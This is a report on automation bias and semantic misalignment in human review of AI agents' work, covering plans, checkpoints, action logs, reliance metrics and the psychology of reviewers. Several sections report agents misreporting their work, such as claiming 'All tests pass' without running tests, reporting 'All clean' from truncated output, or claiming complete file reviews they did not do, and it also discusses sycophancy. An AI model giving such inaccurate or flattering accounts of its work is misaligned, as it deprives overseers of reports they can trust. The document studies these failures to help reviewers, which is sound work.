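# Automation bias and semantic misalignment in the review of AI agents' work

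## What staff are asked to do when they review an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal someone has set. While a chatbot can suggest a time for a meeting, an agent can look through the calendars, choose the time and send the invitations. How much it does alone depends on how it is configured. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives three examples of scheduling a meeting, in order of increasing autonomy: a person picks from suggested times, the agent drafts an invitation for a person to approve, or the agent books the meeting and notifies the user.

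Agents make mistakes, so organisations that use them often have a member of staff review their work. This reviewer approves, corrects or rejects an agent's plan, action or finished output. The reviewer may be the employee who made the request or someone who had no part in it, such as an accounts supervisor who checks invoices an agent has prepared.

A reviewer must decide whether the agent's work is correct and whether it is what was asked for. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, can make the first judgement less reliable. The second is at risk from semantic misalignment, a difference between what the requester meant and the interpretation the agent acted on. Both terms appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells organisations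 to train the people who oversee agents to recognise common failures.

### One task, from request to summary

In *From Review to Reuse*, a study of how people check agents, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up several small office tasks and recorded an agent doing them. In one, the agent had to take a batch of customer reviews, leave out any already in a Google Sheets spreadsheet, label the rest by sentiment and add them to the sheet. The request included the line "Update the new reviews to Google Sheets."

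The agent has to interpret that line before it can act. "New" could mean the reviews not yet in the sheet, which is what the researchers intended, or everything in the batch that just arrived. A colleague might ask what they meant, but an agent may proceed on one reading without recording which.

The agent next writes a plan, which is a list of steps in ordinary language. For this job, the steps might be to open the reviews, read the sheet, label each review and add the rows. The agent then carries out the steps through tool calls. A tool call is a single instruction to another piece of software, such as to open a file, read certain cells or write rows. The software returns a result, which the model processes before choosing its next step. In the recorded run, the agent read the rows already in the sheet but didn't use them, and it added every review, old and new.

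The output is the work itself, such as a spreadsheet. Agents usually also finish with a summary, written by the same language model that did the work. The action record is a separate log of the steps an agent took, including its tool calls and their results. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, writes this log as the calls happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its whole study on this difference. It treats the plan and the summary as text the agent generated about itself, and the log as the one thing to check them against.

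### Before the work

A person can review an agent before it acts, while it works, and after it finishes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found some oversight at all three stages. Much of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where public logs are plentiful, and applying it to office work requires some caution.

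Before an agent acts, a reviewer may approve its whole plan or approve single actions as they come up. Approving single actions requires a checkpoint, a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves. Users of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, an agent for office tasks, can have it show its plan and wait before it does anything significant, and it needs approval to delete anything. The invoice agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* watches a mailbox for suppliers' invoices and prepares drafts for a supervisor. It stops when it cannot identify the vendor, and it needs a person's approval to create a new vendor record.

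At this stage the reviewer sees the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and can change it by writing a sentence or two. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into plans because a design is easier to change than finished code.

A reviewer approving a plan cannot yet see the material the agent has still to open, or know whether the agent will follow the plan. Agents often depart from their plans, so approving a plan does not amount to approving what the agent later does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions and found that, in the 2,646 that had both a stated plan and a log, agents dropped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Departing from the plan is not a fault in itself, since sessions that strayed further from it were no more likely to need a developer's corrections later.

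A plan can also repeat an ambiguity in the request. "Add the new reviews to the sheet" is a sensible line in a plan, but it doesn't specify which reviews count as new. A reviewer who knows what they meant by "new" will tend to read that meaning into the plan.

At a checkpoint, the reviewer sees even less, with only one proposed action and perhaps a short explanation, and not most of the steps that led to it. IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short, because people struggle with long logs and raw data. This seems right, but the reviewer then depends on the system to select the relevant information.

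### During the work

While an agent runs, the reviewer can usually see a list of steps with the finished ones ticked, the current operation and, in some products, the model's written reasoning. Watching the run lets the reviewer stop the agent before an error spreads.

An onlooker may not be able to judge much from this. In the customer-reviews job, a progress list would have shown the agent reading the existing rows, which was the right step. The agent's mistake was not using what it read, and a tick against the step would not have revealed that. IMDA warns that written reasoning, though it seems more informative, may not faithfully explain the agent's actions. Someone watching halfway through also cannot see the finished result.

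The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so people with longer-running agents may behave differently. One developer who did step in found that the agent did not get back on track after a correction, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

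### After the work

The developers discussed review of the finished work more than any other form of oversight. The reviewer has everything only at this stage: the output, the agent's summary and, if the product keeps one in a usable form, the action record. By then, the reviewer can still correct some mistakes, such as duplicate rows in a spreadsheet, but cannot undo other actions, such as sending an email.

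An agent's output shows what it produced, but much less of what it left out or how it got there. Five people checked the customer-reviews job using the request, the progress display and the result, and none of them noticed anything wrong. Wu and colleagues also gave six others a diagram of the steps, which showed that the link between reading the old rows and writing the new ones was missing, and two of them caught the problem. The samples were tiny and the diagram was a research prototype, but the difference is in the direction one would expect.

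The summary is the quickest thing to read and the least dependable. Part of the problem is that no usable summary could mention everything an agent did. In the coding sessions, the agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims about them, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculate that a summary referred to about one action in eleven. The more serious problem is that the claims in a summary can be false. One claim the researchers checked by hand was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run a test.

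Cases like this often start from something the agent really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program that looks for faults in code, cut the output down to one line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and told the user "All clean." The line showed that the check had finished, but not that it had found no faults.

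*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem under controlled conditions. The researchers asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, some of code and some of ordinary documents, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line of it. The agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response was misleading. Usually the agent claimed a complete review, and otherwise it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have covered everything missed faults the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

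Users also encounter this problem outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users have reported, and 10.3% of the reports involve misstatements about what the agent had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. People who write about failures online are not a fair sample of all users, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate. The reports do show that the laboratory result is not just a product of unusual test tasks.

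A reviewer can use the action record to find out whether a test ran, which files the agent opened and which rows it wrote. Microsoft provides a readable version for its invoice agent, a timeline of the main steps taken by the agent and by people. Raw logs are harder to read. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found the available ways of reviewing an agent's steps wordy and cumbersome, and many looked mainly at the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong.

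### Correct, and as asked

The reviewer's two questions need separate answers because an action record can show much of what an agent did, but not what the person who made the request had in mind.

In the spreadsheet job, the agent could have copied every review accurately and labelled each one with the right sentiment. A reviewer who checked every row against the original would then find no mistakes, but the sheet would still be wrong because half of it should not be there. In another job that Wu and colleagues set, the agent had to screen three CVs for a candidate based in Europe. It understood the request but made a factual error by accepting a fictional place as European, which a reviewer could have discovered by looking the place up.

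Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, deliberately produced the first kind of case in software by making 500 small changes to working programs. Each change altered something that the program's documentation specified, but the program still passed its existing tests. One change scored answers by similarity of meaning where the documentation called for an exact match, so the scores no longer meant the same thing. A reviewer who relies on the tests can answer "Is this correct?" only as far as the tests go, and doesn't learn whether the program does what its users wanted.

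Some such departures are not errors. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before it analyses a dataset. This is often reasonable, but it changes which people the analysis describes, and whoever asked for the analysis may well have wanted a say in that. The reviewer has to notice that the agent made a choice in order to catch it.

The second question is harder for a reviewer who did not make the request, because they have only its wording to go on, and the wording can be wrong. In a third job, the request mixed up where two sets of news articles should go. The agent followed it, sending articles meant for the spreadsheet to Slack, a messaging service, and putting articles meant for Slack in the spreadsheet. Comparing the output with the request would not have revealed the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer needed to know what the articles were for.

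Automation bias also matters here, because a reviewer who has already accepted the output has no reason to ask this question. One participant in the CV job saw three CVs in the folder, three entries in the sheet and the word "fit" against one of them, and assumed the agent had succeeded. The participant compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry."

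## What automation bias is

Psychologists who studied airline cockpits named automation bias in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea in a 1996 book chapter, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids", which described people using an automated system's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, replaces checks such as a pilot reading the instruments, or a reviewer of an agent's work opening the source documents, the finished file or the action record. Under this definition, reviewers show bias if they agree with the agent because it has already produced an answer, rather than because they looked at the evidence. The bias only causes harm when the answer is wrong.

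Later definitions are looser than the 1996 wording, which at least describes a behaviour that an observer could look for. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of studies mostly relevant to healthcare, defines the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses almost the same words. These definitions don't specify how much reliance would be right or what the person failed to do.

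Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that automation bias by definition involves contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. They also distinguish a weak form, in which a person never consults contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. The 1996 definition fits the weak form better, because someone who has read the contradicting instrument has already sought the information and has made the mistake in weighing it.

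### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is the commission error, which is acting on a wrong output despite available contrary evidence. The participant who accepted the agent's verdict on the three CVs made this error, since a search for the supposedly European place would have shown that it does not exist.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose an agent reads forty supplier contracts and lists the ones that renew automatically, but leaves one off. The reviewer studies every contract on the list but doesn't open the rest, so the company misses its chance to cancel the one the agent left off.

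Commission and omission errors are easy to tell apart in a cockpit, where a warning system either gives an instruction or stays silent. The distinction is less clear with agents. A batch of drafted invoices is a proposal to pay certain amounts, but a supervisor may also take the lack of any warning as a sign that the invoices are correct. If one invoice is a duplicate, a supervisor who approves it makes both errors at once, by accepting the proposal and by failing to notice the duplication.

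### Complacency, and how attention connects the two

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. It describes how someone monitors a system over time, whereas automation bias shows up in a particular decision. An accounts supervisor who opens one in a hundred invoices from an agent that gets one in ten wrong is complacent, even in a week when every invoice is correct. A supervisor who checks most invoices but approves one whose total doesn't match the attached order shows automation bias without being generally complacent.

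Researchers disagree on how much this distinction matters. Goddard and colleagues describe complacency as insufficient monitoring and discuss it alongside automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They report that the literature is divided, and they use the two terms interchangeably for simplicity.

Earlier work had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, a fault in how people judge. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does, and that automation bias and complacency are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena.

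In their account, a reviewer with several jobs at once cannot attend fully to all of them, and trust in the agent draws her attention away from the job it is handling. Once she stops looking at the underlying documents, she will miss whatever the agent fails to flag and have nothing to check a wrong recommendation against. The same shift of attention therefore leads to both poor monitoring and bad decisions.

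In their model, how far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the system together. Someone might check well on a quiet morning and badly at the end of the month, or check an agent that supplies analysis more carefully than one that recommends a specific action. Sorting staff into complacent and careful people is therefore unhelpful.

But divided attention can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias among people who had only one task, such as reading a scan. An attention-based account also explains the weak form better than the strong one. It can explain why a reviewer looks at a contradictory figure without taking it in, but it's less clear how it would explain why a reviewer notices the figure and decides the agent must know better.

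### Anchoring, delegation and sycophancy

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. If an agent estimates that a project will cost £40,000, a reviewer who works through the costs herself may arrive at £45,000, when she would have reached £60,000 without seeing the agent's figure. This differs from automation bias because she looked for evidence and weighed it, rather than using the agent's output as a replacement for that work. A colleague's figure could have had the same effect. In practice, anchoring and automation bias can be hard to separate, because a reviewer who starts from the agent's figure may also stop looking for evidence sooner.

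People also deliberately leave mental work to tools such as calculators, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. This doesn't have to involve a mistake. A manager can have an agent add up a column of expenses and then check the total against the bank statement. Delegating the sum becomes automation bias only if she relies on the agent's total instead of checking it.

Sycophancy is a fault of language models, a tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to believe. A reviewer who asks an agent, "This total is right, isn't it?" may get agreement whether or not the total is right, and then count that agreement as independent support. Romeo and Conti describe a human tendency to rely too much on systems that reinforce existing beliefs, especially among people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about how the AI works. This tendency would make the problem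 worse. Sycophancy can therefore worsen automation bias, but a developer could reduce sycophancy without changing anything about the reviewer.

### Testing for automation bias

The definition suggests an obvious test for whether a wrong output misled the reviewer who accepted it: would she have decided correctly without it? If she would have made the same mistake alone, the output didn't mislead her.

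Nobody can make the same decision twice with a fresh mind, so one way researchers estimate the effect of an automated aid is to compare people who have one with people who don't. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier and others, describes such an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simple flight simulation while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

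The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had the same instruments and no prompt for those six events, so the difference in omission errors came from having had an aid the rest of the time.

Commission errors are harder to test by comparing the two groups, because the group without the aid never received its instructions. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, so Skitka used the instruments as the standard instead of the other group. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions. An earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups a checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist wrongly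 advised it, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

Comparing groups gives an average effect but can't identify which people would have been right on their own. The other method records each person's answer before and after they see the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

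They set aside every case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. If a reviewer and an agent agree from the start, her final answer doesn't show which of them she relied on. The remaining cases go into two ratios. The first, relative AI reliance, covers cases where the person began with a wrong answer and received correct advice:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

For each case i, CAᵢ is 1 if the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ is 1 if, in addition, the person switched to the right answer. The second ratio, relative self-reliance, covers cases where the person began with the right answer and received incorrect advice:

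RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

IAᵢ is 1 if the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also kept that answer. Both ratios range from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair, (RSR; RAIR), and call the pair the appropriateness of reliance.

For example, a reviewer judges a few hundred expense claims before seeing the agent's verdicts. On 20 of them she is wrong at first and the agent is right. She switches to the agent's verdict on 15 of these, so her RAIR is 0.75. On another 10 she is right at first and the agent is wrong. She keeps her verdict on 6 of these, so her RSR is 0.6. On the other 4 she over-relies on the agent, and these are the cases that meet the test for automation bias. The 5 claims on which she wrongly kept her own verdict show under-reliance, the opposite fault, which researchers also study as algorithm aversion.

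Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple AI classifier. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation had an RSR of about 72%, meaning they gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time. Their RAIR was only about 30%, meaning they kept a wrong answer despite right advice about 70% of the time. Counting only the first kind of mistake would have missed the larger problem.

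Schemmer and colleagues also propose a threshold for when reliance counts as appropriate overall:

AR = 1 if P(H&AI) > max(P(H), P(AI)), and 0 otherwise

P stands for performance, and the person with the AI has to perform better than either the person or the AI alone. Participants without explanations failed, scoring 55.5% before advice and 53.9% after it. Those who saw which words had influenced the classifier improved from 53.9% to 56.3%, slightly above the threshold on average. But the researchers had picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. The classifier's normal accuracy was 86%, and both groups would have fallen far short of that. Whether people rely on a system appropriately thus depends partly on which cases they see.

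None of this is easy to apply in the office. A reviewer usually sees the agent's work before forming a view, so there is no first answer to record. Asking for one changes the review, because a reviewer who has committed to an answer may defend it. An agent's output may also contain dozens of choices, while Schemmer and colleagues' basic measure assumes only one. Most organisations could more easily measure the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers change or reject. But the rate would probably be low both for a reviewer who approves everything and for a careful reviewer of a very good agent.

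### Three difficult cases

The definition is harder to apply when the reviewer is less accurate than the agent, lacks expertise or has very little time.

A reviewer might make mistakes on 10 invoices in 100 when working alone, while the agent she works with makes mistakes on 2. If she always defers to the agent, she will sometimes approve a wrong invoice that she would have got right alone. She relied on the agent too much on that invoice, but always deferring still leaves her with 2 mistakes instead of 10. Schemmer and colleagues propose judging whether such deference is excessive by whether the agent's errors follow a pattern. If the errors are random and leave no sign, she can't do better than follow the more accurate party every time, and it would be odd to call that a bias. If the agent nearly always goes wrong on invoices in foreign currencies, she could check only those and do better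 than either of them alone. Always deferring would then let through errors she could have caught, since the currency is visible on the invoice.

A second reviewer checks everything in an agent's tax calculation, reads the relevant rule and approves the result, because she doesn't know enough tax law to see that the agent applied the wrong exemption. She would have made the same mistake alone, so this is not automation bias, and she isn't complacent either. She needs training in tax, or someone else needs to do the review. However, working alone, she might have realised she was out of her depth and asked a specialist. If the agent's confident, finished calculation kept her from realising this, it contributed to the mistake, and a test based only on whether she would have been right alone will understate its effect.

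The third reviewer has ten seconds for each item. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, even when contrary evidence exists. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. Its human analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths cannot be attributed to automation bias and are better described as the result of wrongful use of the system.

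This seems right if the reviewer has ten seconds, but it is less clear if she has two minutes. Researchers commonly list workload and time pressure among the factors that increase automation bias, so pressure can't always rule it out. The counterfactual test doesn't provide a boundary, because its result depends on what one holds constant. The reviewer would probably have guessed if she'd had ten seconds and no output from the agent, but she might well have been right if she'd had the twenty minutes the job took before the organisation bought the agent. It is reasonable to speak of automation bias only if she had enough time to look at the evidence, and otherwise to hold whoever set the pace responsible.

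### Whether it is a bias at all

Some researchers think much of what is called complacency or automation bias is sensible behaviour. They argue that it is rational for a reviewer to check only some of an agent's outputs, because her attention is limited and every check takes time from other work. Most checks also find nothing, since most outputs are right. On this view, a reviewer who checks only some outputs will sometimes miss an error however well she chooses them, so a missed error doesn't show that she checked too little.

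Some simple arithmetic makes the case for checking rarely. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss this would prevent and c the cost of the check. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, a check finds 80% of errors and an average error costs £300, then a check is worth £1.20. Five minutes of a supervisor's time costs more than that. If one in 20 invoices from new suppliers is wrong, checking those is worth £12 each. A supervisor who skips the first group and reads the second is doing her job well, and will still approve some bad invoices.

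Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator monitoring an industrial system is complacent only if they look at the instruments less often than an ideal operator would. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore work out that ideal rate for each instrument and compare the operator's rate with it, rather than just count missed faults.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Their results support critics of the complacency explanation less than one might expect. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which doesn't fit the idea that people should check a system less often because it is usually right. When they applied the model to earlier data, people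 with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But these people became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as evidence against complacency as the explanation for their poor performance.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticize complacency as a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They make three objections. First, the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. For example, a reviewer is said to have missed an error because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she missed the error. Second, the concept cannot be falsified, since a missed error seems to confirm it and nothing counts against it. Third, people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying what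 people do and putting less weight on states of mind that researchers can only infer. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extend the criticism to their whole field, which they say treats people as components of a work system, by analogy with a machine.

These complaints apply less to automation bias than to complacency, because researchers can test for automation bias without guessing at anyone's state of mind. In Skitka's experiment, students with and without an aid faced the same six unannounced events. The students with the aid missed more of them. If both groups had missed the same number, that would have counted against the idea.

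The same experiment casts doubt on the claim that people are spending their attention wisely. If students with the aid had watched the gauges less to do something more useful, their joystick tracking should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. They didn't find the work any easier, either. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so by their own estimate they had more reason to check the gauges than they really did.

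The overall scores give the critics a good reply. Students with the aid made new mistakes, but they still responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. However, the aid was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students barely improved on this, although the instruments that would have corrected the aid were on the same screen. They did well compared with students working alone, but rather badly compared with what they could have scored by using the aid and the instruments together. The second comparison is the one that matters to an organisation paying someone to review.

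Scarce attention is also a poor explanation for the strong form of automation bias. A reviewer who has noticed that an invoice doesn't match the order has already done the checking, so following the agent anyway saves her very little effort. Following it could still be reasonable if the agent were more reliable than the order, but she would need some reason to think so.

Part of the dispute is about the word "bias". Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts. In the first, a bias is a way of coping with uncertainty by narrowing the possibilities one considers, and it may be useful or even indispensable. In the second, a bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. A habit of trusting a good agent could be a bias in the first sense but not the second, so some critics and defenders may not disagree about the facts.

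The argument that checking rarely is rational also depends on whose interests are counted. The reviewer saves the five minutes, but the company, a supplier or a job applicant may bear the loss from a missed error. So even if checking rarely is sensible for her, it may be too little for everyone else.

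## Why careful people accept wrong outputs

A reviewer can intend to check everything and still approve a wrong output. Psychologists have found several reasons for this, most of them before language models existed. The reason matters because a reviewer who never opens the purchase order needs different help from one who opens it and misses the discrepancy. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" partly because they think it can misdescribe why people make these errors. They argue that the usual responses, training and changes of procedure, don't address every cause.

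### Trust learned from a steady record

People who work with an automated system form a view of how good it is, and they may check it less once that view has settled. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a PC flight simulation. For four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied.

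Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the researchers compared steady systems with changing ones rather than good systems with bad ones. A reviewer might therefore relax even with a mediocre agent if its performance stays the same from week to week.

When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Most office reviewers have other work, but Romeo and Conti, drawing on Lyell and Coiera's review, link automation bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks, which would explain the cases of automation bias in single-task settings in that review. Two hours in a simulator is also very short compared with months of working with an agent. In that time a reviewer would probably see some serious mistakes, and Romeo and Conti note that a failure, particularly the first, can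 greatly reduce trust.

People may start out trusting language models. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

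About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It was wrong about half the time, so participants couldn't have learned from its record that it was reliable. But those whose chatbot was set to be wrong on more puzzles weren't significantly less confident in their answers, and those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its bad advice. Participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so the session may have affected their replies. Even so, an employee may well trust a new agent on its first day because of her experience with other AI tools.

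### Looking less when a system is also looking

An aid can also make people check less for themselves. In Skitka's experiment with the gauges and the map, students who had an aid missed far more of the events it didn't announce than students who had none, probably because they relied on it to watch for them. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to have made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, 23% of students followed all six and only one student followed none.

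This correlation doesn't establish which came first. A student who had followed a string of bad instructions may have found it comfortable to say afterwards that the aid was responsible. Skitka also writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table shows the opposite, with students making fewer errors the more mistakes they believed the aid had made. The table fits the rest of her argument better.

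A moment's inattention also mattered more in the simulation than it does in most office work. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked up too late missed the chance to respond. An invoice, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reviewer approves it.

In Shaw and Nave's study, the puzzles stayed on the screen, but people still did worse with bad advice than with none. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer, but only 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

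The last figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that people tend to think of anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where participants didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. This is still a large effect for puzzles that people can check with a little arithmetic.

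Lack of effort also doesn't fully explain why people accept wrong outputs. Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, for a total of 1,372 participants. In one, they paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. The payment and feedback changed overall performance, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The next cause is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The effect bears on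 the review of agents' work because a good agent's errors are rare.

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later proposed that people adjust in two ways when targets are rare. People give up sooner, because a search that has found nothing so far will probably find nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. On this account, they remain just as able to tell a target from its surroundings. A reviewer who sees one bad invoice in a hundred would still be able to recognise a bad invoice, but she would spend less time on each one and be more reluctant to call any of them wrong.

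An experiment by Kunar and colleagues supports the idea that people's willingness to report a target affects how many they miss. Sixty people with no medical training looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. The researchers falsely told one group that they were missing around 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people given no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't change significantly.

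Forcing people to slow down did little to reduce the effect, so giving up too soon can't be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Someone whose mind has wandered could look at an invoice for a full minute and take in very little.

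Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and weapons in luggage, and among medical professionals at work. Real targets can be rarer than those in the laboratory. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North America. However, Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention may not decline when people read real mammograms as it does over a long laboratory session, perhaps because they know what a missed cancer would mean.

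The figures of 7% and 30% come from visual search and aren't estimates of how many errors an office reviewer misses in an agent's work. A person searching an X-ray for a knife knows roughly what a knife looks like, and everything she needs is in the picture. But a wrong payment term in a contract looks like any other payment term, and the reviewer may need a second document to see that it is wrong. Still, rarity probably doesn't make people more careful with documents than with pictures.

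### The cost of checking, and what explanations change

A reviewer can compare an invoice total with an order at a glance, but she might have to read forty contracts to verify an agent's summary of them. Romeo and Conti report that Lyell and Coiera concluded people are more likely to trust a system too much when it is hard to verify. Reviewers therefore tend to make less effort where the work is hardest to check, which may also be where errors do the most damage.

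An explanation should reduce over-reliance on an AI if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people look for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, an explanation that marked the suggested route reduced over-reliance, since following a line is much quicker than solving a maze. On easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, it made little difference. Explanations that were hard to follow also helped less.

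When an agent processing an invoice writes "The total is £400 above the order; see line 4", the reviewer can check the claim in seconds. If it instead writes three paragraphs on how it reconciled the invoice with the supplier's history, they could take longer to verify than the invoice itself. The reviewer is then likely to skim them, and may take their length as a sign that the agent was thorough.

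Romeo and Conti are less hopeful about explanations in general. In their review of studies with 19,774 participants in all, they conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to people but often fail to make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust. The risk is greatest for less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verification did help.

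These conclusions don't conflict with the maze experiments, because few workplace explanations are as easy to check as a line through a maze. The small improvement in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews also fits these conclusions, because readers can't check whether a review is fake from the highlighted words that influenced a classifier. However, Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, which include much of computer scientists' work on explanations. They also included nothing published after April 2025, so their review can't cover today's agents.

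Language models make part of this problem worse because they can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, while an older classifier could highlight only the parts of the input it had used. Every wrong answer from Shaw and Nave's chatbot came with a short rationale, and people followed most of those answers. The right answers had rationales too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the answer, but the rationales didn't lead most people to notice the mistakes.

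### Fluent, finished text

When a colleague writes a report well, that is some evidence that she also took care over the content. A language model writes equally well whether or not its facts are right, so a reviewer who still judges by the prose will be reassured for no good reason.

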